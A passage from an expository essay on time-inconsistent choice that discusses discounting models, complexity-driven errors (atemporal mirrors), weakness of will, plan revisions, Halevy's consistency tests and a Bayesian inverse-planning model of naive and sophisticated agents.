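This rule can produce the familiar switch. Suppose a person sees $100 and $110 as different amounts, and today and tomorrow as different dates, but sees 30 days and 31 days as about the same. When the choice is between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days, only the amounts seem different, so they choose the $110. When the choice is between $100 today and $110 tomorrow, both the amounts and the dates seem different, so the second stage doesn't decide between them. If their third criterion is to take the earlier payment, they choose the $100.

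No discount function is involved, and sometimes none could reproduce the person's choices. Suppose dates within five days of each other seem similar to the person and amounts $10 apart don't. They then choose $110 in 34 days over $100 in 30 days, and $120 in 38 days over $110 in 34 days. But the dates of the $100 and the $120 are eight days apart, so that choice goes to the third stage, and they take the $100. A discount function gives each payment a single value, so it can't produce this cycle of preferences.

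Rubinstein tested the discounting account by asking 222 students to choose between $467.00 on 17 June 2004 and $607.07 exactly a year later; 55% chose to wait. He asked 234 others to choose between $467.00 on 16 June 2005 and $467.39 the next day, and only 46% chose to wait. If someone won't wait a day in 2005 for 39 cents, and their discount rate falls with delay, they should want at least 39 cents for each earlier day too. Over 365 days this comes to $142.35, which is more than the extra $140.07 they would get for waiting a year. Everyone who refused the 39 cents should therefore have refused the $140.07, so the share who waited should have been no higher in the first question than in the second. The argument applies equally to exponential and beta-delta discounting.

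The gap of nine percentage points is modest, and the choices were hypothetical. Rubinstein calculates that a result like this would arise about 3% of the time if students chose at random. In a second experiment, which gave clearer results, he offered students $1,000 on 1 December or $997 a month earlier, and 54% took the earlier payment. He also offered them a series of four payments of $1,000, the last on 1 December, or four payments of $997, each a month earlier. Only 34% chose the earlier series. Under hyperbolic discounting, a person who would give up $3 to bring the December payment forward should be at least as willing to do so for the payments due sooner. Of the 81 students who answered both questions, 19 contradicted this prediction by choosing the earlier single payment but the later series. Another 6 chose the earlier dates only for the series, which the theory allows.

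These results are better evidence against the discount functions than for Rubinstein's rule. He doesn't say in advance which amounts or dates will seem similar, and to explain the second experiment he has to suppose that $1,000 and $997 seem less similar when there are four of each. A rule this flexible could fit many other results. But the experiments suggest that the way a question presents the amounts and dates affects how patient people seem.

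### Discounting where nothing is delayed

If people misjudge delayed payments because the arithmetic is hard, they should make the same mistakes when the arithmetic is equally hard but nobody has to wait. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025), in *Complexity and Time*, tested this with problems they call atemporal mirrors. The mirror of "$50 in 12 months" is $50 shrunk 12 times, by 4% each time, and paid immediately. Its correct value is 50 × 0.96^12, or about $30.64. A person's time preferences can't affect that value, and anyone who values the payment differently is giving up money.

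The experimenters gave 500 people 18 problems about delayed payments and the 18 matching mirrors, in a random order. In each problem, participants compared one payment with a list of smaller ones that came sooner or, in the mirrors, had shrunk fewer times. The point where they switched between the two showed how much they thought the first payment was worth. In the mirrors, people undervalued payments that had shrunk a few times and overvalued those that had shrunk many times, so they appeared very impatient over short "delays" and less so over long ones, just as they did when the delays were real. By Enke and colleagues' measure, this fall in impatience was 86% as strong in the mirrors as with real delays.

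People who gave a low value to a mirror also tended to give a low value to the matching delayed payment. The correlation was 0.34, after removing the part that arises because more delay or more shrinking lowers everyone's answers. Answers to one kind of problem therefore account for about 12% of the remaining variation in answers to the other. The correlation is about as strong as the one between people's answers to the same questions about delay, asked months apart.

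The mirrors also show how fitting a standard model can mislead an observer. When Enke and colleagues fitted beta-delta discounting to the mirror data, they recovered δ = 0.96, the correct figure for each step. But they also got β = 0.85, which would make $50 shrunk once worth about $41 instead of $48. Economists would normally take a β of 0.85 as strong evidence of present bias, but every payment in the mirrors was immediate, so present bias can't explain it.

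Enke and Graeber (2021), in *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, explain how imprecision could produce this pattern. People who are unsure of the right answer partly fall back on a default that doesn't depend on the delay, so their answers to different problems end up too close together. Suppose that the default for a $50 payment is $25, and that people put a weight of 80% on the correct value and 20% on the default:

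| Times shrunk | Correct value of $50 | Value people give | Apparent annual discount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $48.00 | $43.40 | 82% |
| 12 | $30.64 | $29.51 | 41% |
| 84 | $1.62 | $6.30 | 26% |

The last column treats each shrinking step as a month. The correct figure is 39% in every row, but someone who leans only slightly towards the middle appears to discount very steeply at first and then much less.

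### People who know they are unsure

If imprecision is the cause, people who are sure of their answers should look more like exponential discounters. To test this, Enke and colleagues asked another 645 people about delayed payments and, after each problem, asked how certain they were that their answer reflected what the payment was worth to them. They call people's stated doubt "cognitive uncertainty." They also repeated two of the problems to see whether people would give the same answers.

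People expressed some doubt about 75% of their decisions and gave a different answer to 60% of the repeated problems. Their apparent annual impatience was 4.5 times higher over about a month than over about seven years when they expressed doubt, but only twice as high when they expressed none. The pattern was similar among 500 people who chose between real restaurant-delivery vouchers, each valid for a single week, so the results don't depend on imaginary payments.

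When people had no doubt about their decisions and made them consistently, their impatience fell with delay only a tenth as fast as it did in other decisions. Enke and colleagues conclude that errors cause at least 90% of the fall. This assumes that confident and doubtful people have the same underlying preferences, which they might not. The link between doubt and the hyperbolic pattern also appears when comparing each person's more and less certain decisions, which gives the conclusion some support.

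They also made the problems harder. For 153 people they wrote amounts as sums, so that $40 became "(4*8/2)+(8*9/2)-12" dollars, and for 149 others they did the same to the dates. Everyone had 25 seconds to answer. Average uncertainty rose from 21.7% to 35.2%. People looked more impatient over short delays, and their apparent impatience fell more steeply as the delays grew. Either the sums or the time limit could be responsible, but writing $40 as a sum presumably didn't change people's underlying preferences. Similarly, Enke and Graeber found that distracting people with an addition task made them less patient over short delays and more patient over very long ones.

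People who doubt their choices also seem to suspect that they are making mistakes. When Enke and Graeber surprised participants with economists' advice to choose the most patient option, those who had expressed doubt were twice as likely to become more patient. Someone acting only on a strong preference for the present would have had less reason to follow the advice.

### Are the mirrors just confusing?

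Mirrors have been controversial since Oprea used them to study risk. He paired, for example, a lottery with a 10% chance of $25 with a certain payment of 10% of $25. He found that people make similar errors on both, and argued that well-known attitudes to risk are partly mistakes caused by complexity. *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment*, a re-analysis by Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu, attributes this similarity to a confusing experiment. Three-quarters of Oprea's participants made at least one mistake on the comprehension questions. Among the rest, the typical participant valued the mirrors correctly but still showed the usual attitudes to risk in the lotteries.

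A post on the research blog Data Colada explains how confusion could produce the result. People who aren't paying attention tend to answer near the middle of the scale. The right answer for 10% of $25 is near the bottom, so their answers are usually too high, and for 90% of $25 they are usually too low. They will do this with both lotteries and mirrors, so their errors on the two will also correlate. About 21% of Oprea's participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

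Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, responds that the comprehension questions were meant to teach people the task, and that their error rate dropped sharply as they went along. He also shows that among people who made no mistakes on these questions, the original pattern survives if one looks at the average instead of the median, and the correlation between lotteries and mirrors survives too. Both sides' numbers can be right, because many people who understood the task valued the mirrors correctly, and those who didn't mostly erred in the direction Oprea predicted. But careless answers would mostly err in the same direction, so this doesn't answer the objection in the blog post.

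The dispute is about lotteries, but the objection also applies to delays. In the table above, the pull towards $25 could equally come from a sincere but imprecise estimate or from a bored participant clicking in the middle of the list. Enke and Graeber found the same patterns when participants stated a value directly instead of choosing from a list. This makes the list's layout a less likely cause, but it doesn't rule out carelessness.

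Either way, an observer who estimates β from the shape of the curve will mistake both kinds of error for present bias. It is unclear how much the experiments reveal about decisions that people care about. People may try harder when choosing a pension than when valuing a shrunken $50, but the pension is also a much harder problem.

### What the mirrors leave unexplained

The mirror experiments explain why measured discount rates fall with delay, but not why people switch. In the table of shrunken payments, the choice depends on the number of steps between the two options. Someone who misjudges a six-month gap will misjudge it the same way whether it starts today or in six months, so they have no reason to change their ranking as the dates get closer.

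Economists can test for this with a front-end delay design. For example, they ask a person to choose between a payment today and a larger one in six months, then between the same two payments, each six months later. The gap stays the same, so any difference in the answers must come from how near the first payment is. Enke and colleagues included such problems. With real delays, pushing both payments back lowered apparent annual impatience by about 3 to 4 percentage points, the direction present bias predicts. In the mirrors, the effect went the other way. The effect was also no stronger among people who doubted their answers or on harder problems.

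They therefore recommend front-end delays for measuring present bias over money, because complexity doesn't seem to distort the results. Enke and Graeber likewise need both present bias and cognitive uncertainty to fit people's choices, though uncertainty improves the fit twice as much as present bias does. Errors of calculation may account for most of the curve, but a small preference for the present remains, and that preference is what would make someone switch.

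This also causes some trouble for Gabaix and Laibson's model, in which each reward becomes easier to judge as it gets closer. Delaying both rewards should therefore change people's choices, especially when they are unsure, but the experiments didn't find a larger change among people with more doubt. Enke and colleagues also point out that noise from imagining the future can't explain errors about immediate payments. They think the difficulty lies in combining several pieces of information into one value.

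However, almost all of these problems were about money, and even the vouchers came in dollar amounts. People already know what $40 is, whether it arrives now or in six months, so they had little to imagine. A worker ordering a snack on Monday needs hardly any arithmetic but has to predict how hungry and tired they will be on Friday. Enke and colleagues think that complexity may distort choices about consumption too, but say that testing this will require new kinds of experiments.

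## Switches that come from new information or changed values

The worker who ordered fruit and then takes chocolate may have neither discounted Saturday's benefit nor misjudged it. Something may have changed between Monday and Friday. A change of mind, as we use the term, is a switch caused by new information or by a change in the person's values. It covers four cases:

- The worker learns a fact. A colleague tells them that this week's apples are mealy.
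- The worker has a taste shock, which is a temporary, partly unpredictable change in how much an option is worth to someone. They skipped lunch, so chocolate appeals more than usual.
- The worker's values change for good. They stop caring about eating well.
- The worker's patience changes. They still agree that fruit would make Saturday better, but Saturday now matters less to them.

A change in patience is easy to confuse with hyperbolic discounting. A hyperbolic discounter keeps the same discount function, so they order fruit again the next Monday. With the snack values used earlier, a worker who discounts exponentially but whose δ falls from 0.9 to 0.5 during the week orders fruit, takes chocolate on Friday, and orders chocolate the following Monday because their discount function has changed.

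We can also ask what the worker would have ordered on Monday if they had known what would be different on Friday. They would have ordered chocolate if they had known about the apples, and probably also if they had known they would miss lunch. In these cases the switch is consistent, because their Monday and Friday selves agree about what to do in each situation. The two selves disagree when values or patience change. For example, a worker who learned on Monday that they were about to stop caring about their health might have ordered the fruit anyway and asked a colleague to hide the chocolate.

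### The dieter and the cake

Suppose a dieter resolves in the morning to skip dessert. That evening a waiter puts a cake on the table, and the dieter concludes that one slice is harmless and that the diet was too strict anyway. They eat the cake believing this is the best thing to do, and if asked, they would say they had changed their mind.

The philosopher Richard Holton's *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* describes three ways a strong desire can defeat a plan. It can make people act against their judgement, or act before they have judged anything. It can also corrupt their judgement, so that they do what they now think best but would not have thought best in a cooler moment. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (Liberman 2016) quotes a later book in which Holton calls this last effect "judgment shift" and says that temptation normally causes it. Holton thinks people foresee that they will probably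 give in. They find it uncomfortable to expect to do something they think is wrong, and the easiest way to relieve the discomfort is to stop thinking it is wrong.

Philosophers have traditionally said that weak-willed people act against their better judgement, which the dieter doesn't do. Holton says instead that weak-willed people unreasonably revise a resolution because of the desires it was meant to resist. He argues for this from how people ordinarily use the term. Someone who thinks he should give up meat, but has never intended to, is inconsistent without being weak-willed. If he kept vowing to give it up and then giving in, people would call him weak. Holton's definition can also cover the dieter, who made a resolution and dropped it when the cake arrived. Giving in to such a desire can be reasonable. Someone who resolves to go two days without water, just to see what it feels like,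 and is desperately thirsty after one day would be stubborn to continue. Holton also doesn't count it as weakness when people drop a resolution because they come to believe that it rested on a false premise, unless the new belief is a rationalisation that the desire produced.

This exception suggests asking whether the dieter would have reached the same conclusion from the same facts with no cake in front of them. If so, they have changed their mind. If not, the desire has distorted their evaluation, and the switch is an error of judgement. The dieter may also be having a taste shock, because cake is more appealing up close, but that changes only how much they want the cake. A judgement shift also changes what they believe about the diet.

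Two findings that Holton cites support this picture. In Walter Mischel's experiments, children could have one cookie at any time or two if they waited for an adult to return. Children who could see the cookies were far worse at waiting than those who could not. They all knew what a cookie was and faced the same choice, so neither new information nor the length of the delay explains the difference. This doesn't show that the children's judgement changed, because seeing a cookie may just have made them want it more. The second finding bears more directly on judgement. When the reward for holding out is only slightly better than the reward for giving in, thinking about the benefits of holding out makes people more likely to give in. Holton reports the explanation that people under temptation judge those benefits to be less valuable.

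However, temptation can draw attention to real considerations. Liberman describes someone who resolved to go to the gym at 7 a.m. but wakes up exhausted. Their tiredness is a real reason to stay in bed, though they may give it more weight than they would on reflection. She contrasts this with a recovering alcoholic who feels drawn to a bottle of whiskey but doesn't believe he has any reason to drink. An observer who treats every change of mind under temptation as corrupted judgement will sometimes dismiss a sensible decision to rest.

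The everyday idea of weakness may also be a poor guide to why someone switched. May and Holton, in *What in the world is weakness of will?*, found that neither breaking a resolution nor acting against one's judgement is enough on its own for people to call someone weak-willed, and that their verdict depends partly on whether the action is morally good or bad. Someone who calls the dieter weak may therefore be expressing disapproval of eating the cake more than explaining the switch. Stroud and Svirsky (2025), in *Notes to Weakness of Will*, report that Holton became less sure that his definition matches ordinary usage.

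### Thinking it through for the first time

Now suppose the worker chose without thinking on Monday but thinks for ten minutes on Friday. They remember that they are cooking a large dinner full of vegetables that evening, so the fruit would add little, and they take the chocolate. They knew about the dinner on Monday but didn't connect it with the snack.

By our definition this person hasn't changed their mind, because they learned no new fact and their values are the same, although in everyday speech we would say they had. They evaluated the options badly on Monday and better on Friday, so the switch comes from limited computation. The worker who hears about the mealy apples, by contrast, made the right choice on Monday given what they knew.

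It is hard to tell from behaviour whether someone switched because they received new information or because they thought more. The results of thinking can arrive as unpredictably as news, and a person with noisy foresight also acts as if they were receiving information over time. It is also hard to tell thinking about values from a change in values. Someone who has always known how farmers raise animals may think about it seriously for the first time and give up meat. They may have worked out what their existing values implied or come to care about something new, and they might not know which.

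### What a change of plan can prove

People can switch because of taste shocks. Strack and Taubinsky (2026), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, prove that a switch almost never shows anything more than this if the observer knows only how a person ranked the options in advance and on the day.

Suppose chocolate is better than fruit by 1 unit of utility on 80% of days, and fruit is better than chocolate by 5 units on the other 20%. On Monday, the worker doesn't know which kind of day Friday will be. Fruit's expected advantage is 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2, so they order fruit. On Friday they do know, and four times out of five they take the chocolate. They abandon most of their plans, always in favour of the unhealthy snack, even though they are perfectly patient and calculate correctly.

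This works because the observer sees which snack the worker prefers but not by how much. Fruit can be the right order even if the worker seldom wants it, provided they prefer it strongly enough on the days they do. If the worker takes chocolate on a share s of days, ordering fruit makes sense when its average advantage on fruit days is more than s/(1 − s) times chocolate's average advantage on chocolate days.

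| Share of days they take chocolate | How many times larger fruit's advantage must be |
| --- | --- |
| 60% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 4 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |
| 100% | No number is large enough |

The choices contradict each other only in the last row. A consistent worker who always prefers chocolate on the day would have ordered chocolate.

The theorem extends this to longer menus. In Strack and Taubinsky's model, u_s(x) is the utility of option x in state s, where the state includes everything the person learns between the two choices, and p_s is the state's probability. A time-consistent person ranks the options by their expected utility, Σ p_s u_s(x), in advance and by u_s(x) on the day. The theorem assumes that the options lie along a line, such as the share of a job to do this week rather than next, and that the person's preferences on the day are single-peaked, meaning that they have one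 favourite point and like options less the further they are from it in either direction. A choice between two snacks always meets this condition.

An observer who knows a person's full advance ranking can reject time consistency only if the person ranks some pair of options one way in advance and the other way in every state on the day. For example, if someone plans to do half the job this week, the observer can reject consistency only if they always end up doing less than half, or always more. If they stick to the plan even once, or revise it once in the opposite direction, some set of utilities will make all their choices consistent. Strack and Taubinsky know of no study of revised plans in which time consistency can be rejected on this basis.

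Contradictions can be subtler when the options have no natural order. Strack and Taubinsky construct an example with six options and two states in which no preference between two options reverses in both states. In advance, the person prefers a random draw from options 2, 4 and 6 to one from 1, 3 and 5, but on the day they prefer the opposite in both states. No time-consistent person could have these preferences. Such cases require a particular pattern of rankings, so longer menus don't make inconsistency much easier to detect.

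The theorem also assumes that the person knows the true odds of each state, so someone who always expects to be less busy next week than they turn out to be is not time consistent in Strack and Taubinsky's sense. But an observer who sees only the revisions can't distinguish this over-optimism from a run of taste shocks either.

Revisions are much more informative if little changes between the two choices. A present-biased person whose circumstances and tastes stay the same will often make the same reversal every time. Even when tastes vary, the observer may have reason to think some utilities are implausible. For example, if the observer is confident that fruit is never more than three times as important as chocolate, they can reject the hypothesis that a worker who switches on 80% of days is consistent.

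### The Amsterdam snacks again

Strack and Taubinsky apply this to Read and van Leeuwen's study, in which about 50% of people chose a healthy snack a week ahead and about 20% did on the day. Suppose everyone has the preferences in the example above, but 62% already know on Monday which snack they will want and 38% don't. All of the 38% order fruit. So do a fifth of the 62%, or about 12% of everyone, which makes 50% in total. On the day, 20% take fruit. About 30% of people switch from fruit to chocolate, and nobody switches the other way. (The working paper puts this at 38%, but a fifth of the people who ordered without knowing still want fruit on the day.)

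This is close to what happened in Amsterdam, where about 35% of people switched away from fruit and only five people switched to it. A few people with the opposite tastes, who usually want fruit slightly more but occasionally want chocolate badly, would account for the five. As argued earlier, such lopsided switching rules out equal random errors on both days, but it is consistent with taste shocks that people can't foresee.

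It is less clear that this happened. Strack and Taubinsky suppose that people occasionally feel gorged and crave something cleansing. But the switch also appeared among people who were equally hungry on both occasions, so the taste shocks would have to come largely from something other than hunger. Many people would also have to want fruit rarely but intensely. Temptation seems a more natural explanation, though the choices alone don't establish it.

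There is some evidence that people's circumstances matter a great deal. If switching came only from stable differences in how people discount, the same people should switch each time. Strack and Taubinsky cite a food-delivery experiment in which Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger observed people's revisions on two occasions. The correlation between people's tendencies to switch to less healthy food on the two occasions was between 0.2 and 0.33, so stable differences explain only 4% to 11% of the variation. The rest could come from taste shocks or new information, though ordinary inconsistency in answering would also lower the correlation. Also, if everyone had the same present bias, it could cause many of the switches without contributing to the differences between people that these figures measure.

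### Why estimates of present bias depend on what people learn

Estimates of the size of someone's present bias also depend on assumptions about what the person learned. Strack and Taubinsky imagine someone who plans to split a task evenly between two sessions. When the first session arrives, the person does 45% of the work in it on average, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. An economist who assumes that the person learns how hard both sessions will be, and that the two difficulties vary independently with the same distribution, estimates β = 0.82, which is a typical present bias.

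If the person learns only how hard the first session is, the estimate of β falls to 0.72. A few very hard days raise the session's expected difficulty, so on a typical day it is easier than they planned for. A consistent person would therefore usually do more than half the work in the first session. This person does less, so their present bias must be stronger. Other assumptions about how the difficulties of the two sessions are related give estimates from 0.56 to 1.53, with the same burden of effort and exactly the same behaviour. A β above 1 would mean the person gives extra weight to the future.

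### How prices can help

The observer can do better by learning how strongly people prefer one option to the other. Strack and Taubinsky suggest asking the worker, on Monday and again on Friday, how much they would pay for their preferred snack, with payment on the same later date in both cases. If a dollar is worth the same to the worker however hungry they are, a consistent worker's price on Monday should equal their average price on Friday.

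Suppose the worker would pay $5 to get fruit instead of chocolate on one Friday in five, and $1 to get chocolate instead of fruit on the other Fridays. On average, fruit is worth 20 cents more to them than chocolate. If on Monday they would pay 20 cents to get fruit instead of chocolate that Friday, their switches are consistent. If they would pay $1, their switches are inconsistent, because on Fridays they value chocolate more on average, relative to fruit, than they did on Monday.

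The same approach can measure present bias. Say someone asks for $8 to do an extra hour of work next week. When the hour comes, they ask for $6 on easy days and $14 on hard days. The two are equally common, so the average is $10. All the payments arrive much later. A beta-delta discounter gives full weight to immediate work but multiplies the value of the later money by β, so on the day they ask for 1/β times as much on average. Here β is 8/10 = 0.8. Averaging over easy and hard days keeps the difference between them from distorting the estimate.

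For this to work, the value of money must not depend on whatever changes the appeal of the snack or the work. The observer must also know how the person values different amounts of money. These conditions are reasonable for a few dollars paid some time later, but not for large sums paid to someone whose income might fall in the meantime. Hours of work due in a year would do as well as money, since people are unlikely to learn anything this week about how busy they will be then.

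When the conditions fail, the observer may only be able to narrow β to a range. Strack and Taubinsky calculate that a work experiment by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger is consistent with any β between 0.66 and 1.12, even after excluding the most extreme fifth of the estimates. A gap in prices also doesn't prove that someone is present-biased, because a person who repeatedly underestimates how tired they will be would ask for too little in advance too.

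### Asking about the same dates twice

Many experiments on discounting never observe a switch. They ask people at one sitting about payments that are close and payments that are further away, and infer that anyone who is less patient about the close ones would later change their plans. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, shows what this inference takes for granted. He uses three choices:

| | When the person chooses | Sooner payment | Later payment |
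| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near choice | Today | $100 today | A different amount in a week |
| Distant choice | Today | $100 in four weeks | A different amount in five weeks |
| Revised choice | In four weeks | $100 immediately | A different amount a week later |

For each choice, the experimenter finds the smallest later payment for which the person would wait. Three properties then compare these amounts:

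- Stationarity means that the near and distant amounts are the same. At any one moment, the person's ranking depends on the payments and the gap between them, not on how far off they are.
- Time consistency means that the distant and revised amounts are the same. The person ranks payments on the same two dates the same way as the dates approach.
- Time invariance means that the near and revised amounts are the same. The person gives the same answer to "now or in a week?" whenever somebody asks.

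Any two of these properties imply the third. For example, if the near amount equals the distant amount and the distant amount equals the revised amount, all three amounts are equal. The same reasoning applies to the other pairs, so a person can satisfy all three properties, only one, or none.

Someone with a fixed hyperbolic discount function satisfies only time invariance. They might want $105 to wait a week starting today, $102 to wait a week starting in a month, and $105 again once the month has passed. If the amounts are $102, $102 and $105 instead, the person satisfies only stationarity, and something about them or their situation has changed. If the amounts are $105, $102 and $102, the person satisfies only time consistency. They were less patient about the near choice than the distant one, but they kept to their plan when the month was up.

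Halevy gave these choices to first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia during their weekly tutorials, so collecting a later payment took no extra effort. The later payment ranged from $99 to $110, and he also ran a version with a tenth of the stakes. In the main experiment, the students knew that they would choose again after four weeks and that a coin toss would decide which choice counted. Other students chose again after five weeks without knowing in advance what they would be asked, and only their later choice counted. The results for the $100 choices were:

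| Properties the students satisfied | Main experiment (117 students) | Surprise version (59 students) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three | 35% | 37% |
| Only time invariance | 10% | 10% |
| Only stationarity | 21% | 20% |
| Only time consistency | 13% | 5% |
| None | 21% | 27% |

Overall, 48% of students in the main experiment and 42% in the surprise version were time consistent. These figures rise to 60% and 56% if one-dollar differences are ignored, which seems reasonable because the amounts went up in one-dollar steps.

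Few students behaved as a fixed present bias predicts. In the main experiment, only 12 of the 61 inconsistent students satisfied time invariance, and only 3 of those 12 were more impatient about the near payments. About twice as many as those 12 satisfied only stationarity, so an experiment with a single sitting would have classed them as exponential discounters and missed their inconsistency. Of the 61 inconsistent students, 37 became less patient as the payments approached and 24 became more patient, a split that could easily be due to chance. The Amsterdam snack choices were far more lopsided, which may reflect the difference between food and money.

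Halevy thinks that shortage of cash explains many of the changes. Twenty-five students in the main experiment took every immediate payment in either the near or the revised choice, even when waiting a week would have earned them an extra 10%. A strong, stable present bias should have led them to do this both times, but only 4 did. The 25 included 18 of the 37 students who became less patient. Distrust may explain why some students satisfied only time consistency. They may have doubted that the experimenter would pay, but been willing to wait another week if the money was still on offer a month later.

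### When nothing important has changed

A person can violate time invariance without changing their mind. Schwarz, in *Time consistency and stationarity*, imagines someone who likes a glass of wine now and then but not two days in a row. They had none yesterday and will have none tomorrow, so they want wine today. They expect to have some in nine days, so they don't want any in ten. When the tenth day comes, they still don't want any.

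This person violates stationarity and time invariance but is consistent. Their values are the same on both days, and they have learned nothing new. They answer "wine today or not?" differently because they had wine the day before. Schwarz argues that Halevy's definitions rest on an unstated assumption that people's preferences for one date don't depend on what happens on others. That assumption is probably harmless for a single payment of $100, but not for snacks, since someone might prefer fruit on Friday just because they had cake on Thursday.

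### Farmers in Nigeria and adults in Denmark

*Be patient when measuring hyperbolic discounting* (Janssens, Kramer and Swart, 2017) reports a similar test with 240 members of farming households in rural Nigeria. Participants divided ten vouchers between tomorrow and a month from now, and between two and three months from now. Later vouchers were always worth 200 naira, and sooner ones were worth the same or less. Two months later, interviewers returned unexpectedly, showed participants their allocation for the second pair of dates and let them revise it. Seeing their earlier choices should have made it easy to stay consistent, but 43.4% of participants changed their allocation. Only 24.2% violated both time consistency and stationarity, as a hyperbolic discounter would. In nearly half of these cases the two violations went in opposite directions, one towards the sooner payment and the other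 towards the later.

The study also has better evidence about money problems than Halevy's. Average household wealth fell by about 10,000 naira between the two visits, five times the most anyone could earn from the experiment. Participants who violated time consistency but not stationarity had lost more wealth than the others and found it harder to borrow. A farmer who knows that cash will be short in two months can ask for more of those vouchers early and has no reason to revise. If the shortage is unexpected, the farmer makes the same patient choice for both sets of dates, then revises after learning that the money is needed sooner than planned, perhaps without any change in patience.

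In *Constant Discounting, Temporal Instability, and Dynamic Inconsistency in Denmark* (2024), Harrison, Lau and Yoo report what looks more like a change in patience. They tested 413 Danish adults in 2009 and 182 of them again in 2010, and adjusted for who agreed to take part and who came back. In the first round, the average annual discount rate was 10.9% and the average β was 1.002, which showed no sign of present bias. In the second round, the discount rate was 7.5% and β was 0.989. They could not reject exponential discounting for the population as a whole, but they rejected time invariance and time consistency.

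Someone with the average discount rate in each year might face a choice between 3,000 kroner on some date in 2011 and 3,270 kroner, or 9% more, a year later. (This example ignores β and treats each extra krone as equally valuable.) In 2009 they would plan to take the 3,000, because they would need at least 10.9% more to wait. In 2010 they would plan to wait, because 9% would then be enough. Someone giving in to temptation would switch the other way, so an observer who expected every inconsistency to come from present bias could not explain this switch. The change in the estimates might reflect a real change in how much people cared about the future or, as in Nigeria, a change in what they could afford.

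## Inferring preferences by modelling how a person plans

To treat switches as more than noise, an observer needs a model that would produce them. The usual approach is still inverse planning, but the model of the person's planning can now include impatience, short-sightedness or forgetfulness. The observer infers how impatient or forgetful the person is along with what they want.

### A walk past the donut shop

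Evans and colleagues model people who discount hyperbolically and may have false beliefs. In their model, a person in state s takes action a with the softmax probability

C(a; s, d) ∝ exp(α · EU(s, a, d)),

where α is again the noise parameter, and d is the delay between the moment of planning and the moment of acting. The expected utility is

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)].

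The first term is the discounted utility of the action itself. The second is the expected value of everything that follows, where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the person expects to take there. The definition is recursive, so the program follows each plan to its end and adds up the terms. When k = 0, the person doesn't discount.

Naive and sophisticated agents differ in a single term, the one they use to predict their future action a′. The naive agent uses C(a′; s′, d + 1), as if their future self will still measure delays from today. The sophisticated agent uses C(a′; s′, 0). When the time comes, both agents choose with d = 0, so only the sophisticated agent predicts correctly.

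Evans and colleagues apply this to a small street map with two branches of a donut shop, a vegetarian cafe and a noodle shop. Each place gives one utility on arrival and another a step later, so donuts can be pleasant at first and regrettable afterwards. Suppose, purely for illustration, that donuts are worth 10 on arrival and −4 a step later, the cafe is worth 8 and then 10, and k = 1. One donut shop is two steps from the start. The short route to the cafe passes the other donut shop after three steps and reaches the cafe after four. A longer route avoids the donuts and takes five steps.

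| | Value seen from the start | Value at the door of the second donut shop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nearer donut shop | 2.33 | – |
| Second donut shop | 1.70 | 8.00 |
| Cafe by the short route | 3.27 | 7.33 |
| Cafe by the long route | 2.76 | – |

A naive walker sets off for the cafe by the short route and ends up eating donuts. A sophisticated walker knows that the short route leads to donuts, which are worth only 1.70 when judged from the start, and so takes the long route.

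The observer sees only the path and has to infer what produced it. Evans and colleagues treat the person's utilities, beliefs, discount rate k and noise parameter α as unknown, along with whether the person is a naive discounter, a sophisticated one or not a discounter.

The method gives every value within a fixed range the same prior probability, divides the ranges into a grid, and applies Bayes' rule to every combination of values on the grid.

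The result is a joint distribution, which shows how a conclusion about one unknown depends on the others. Suppose the observer of the naive walker knows everything in the example except the cafe's later benefit. If this benefit were below 4.4, the walker would have gone straight to the nearer donut shop. If it were above 12, they would have walked past the second donut shop. The benefit must therefore be between 4.4 and 12, which is enough for the walker to set out for the cafe but not enough for them to resist the donuts. The sophisticated walker's detour narrows the range to 7–12, because someone who expected to resist would have taken the short route.

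The model can also explain the detour by a false belief. Suppose the long route passes the noodle shop, which is closed. The walker may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. The detour is evidence that they like noodles if the observer thinks they expected the shop to be open, but it isn't evidence for or against this if they knew it was closed.

### Preferring what one chooses less often

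In another example, the same person makes three trips from different places on the map, eating donuts twice and going to the cafe once. An observer who only counted choices, like the simple softmax observer in the snack example, would be 73% confident that this person prefers donuts. Evans and colleagues' model gives a 59% probability that the person prefers the cafe.

This conclusion comes from taking the route into account. On the one trip to the cafe, the person took the long way round. Someone who preferred the cafe but expected to give in to temptation would have a good reason to do this, while someone who preferred donuts would have little. The two donut meals are weaker evidence, since a person who prefers the cafe might also eat donuts when they are close. A model without time inconsistency has to treat the cafe trip as an error. Its predictions about future trips are then vague,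 because it treats the person's choices as rather random.

The probability of 0.59 only slightly favours the cafe, and it depends on the prior. It rises if the observer starts out thinking that people rarely make large random errors. This is reasonable, but it means that the observer's assumptions about how careless people are can affect their conclusions about what someone likes.

### Comparing the model with human observers

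Evans and colleagues ran three experiments to find out whether ordinary people make similar inferences.

In the first, 120 people saw either the naive or the sophisticated walk. They knew that the walker had accurate information, and they had already seen two trips that suggested the walker preferred the cafe. They then rated four explanations from 1 to 3. They rated giving in to temptation highest for the naive walk and avoiding temptation highest for the sophisticated one. Wanting variety, or simply preferring donuts or a long walk, scored lower. Participants didn't have to think of temptation themselves, but the researchers had chosen the four explanations from those that people in a pilot study gave most often.

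In the second experiment, participants saw one walk, with no earlier trips and no assurance that the walker knew what was open, and wrote their own explanations. There were 31 people in the naive condition and 40 in the sophisticated one. Most explained the walk by a false belief or an ordinary preference, such as that the walker hadn't known about the nearer donut shop or liked the second one better. Temptation was less common. In each condition, the model's three most plausible kinds of explanation were the same as the participants', and it also ranked temptation below beliefs and preferences. This is because, as in the example above, temptation explains the walk only if the cafe's appeal falls within a limited range, while a false belief explains it for many different values.

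In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three trips and judged which place the walker preferred. The cafe was chosen by 54%, close to the model's 59%. Evans and colleagues report a margin of 7 percentage points either way, a range that includes an even split. If each person gave one answer, 7 points is about one standard error, and the 95% margin would be about 14. So the experiment doesn't show that most people infer a preference for the cafe, but it does suggest that people don't simply count choices, since nearly everyone would then have said donuts.

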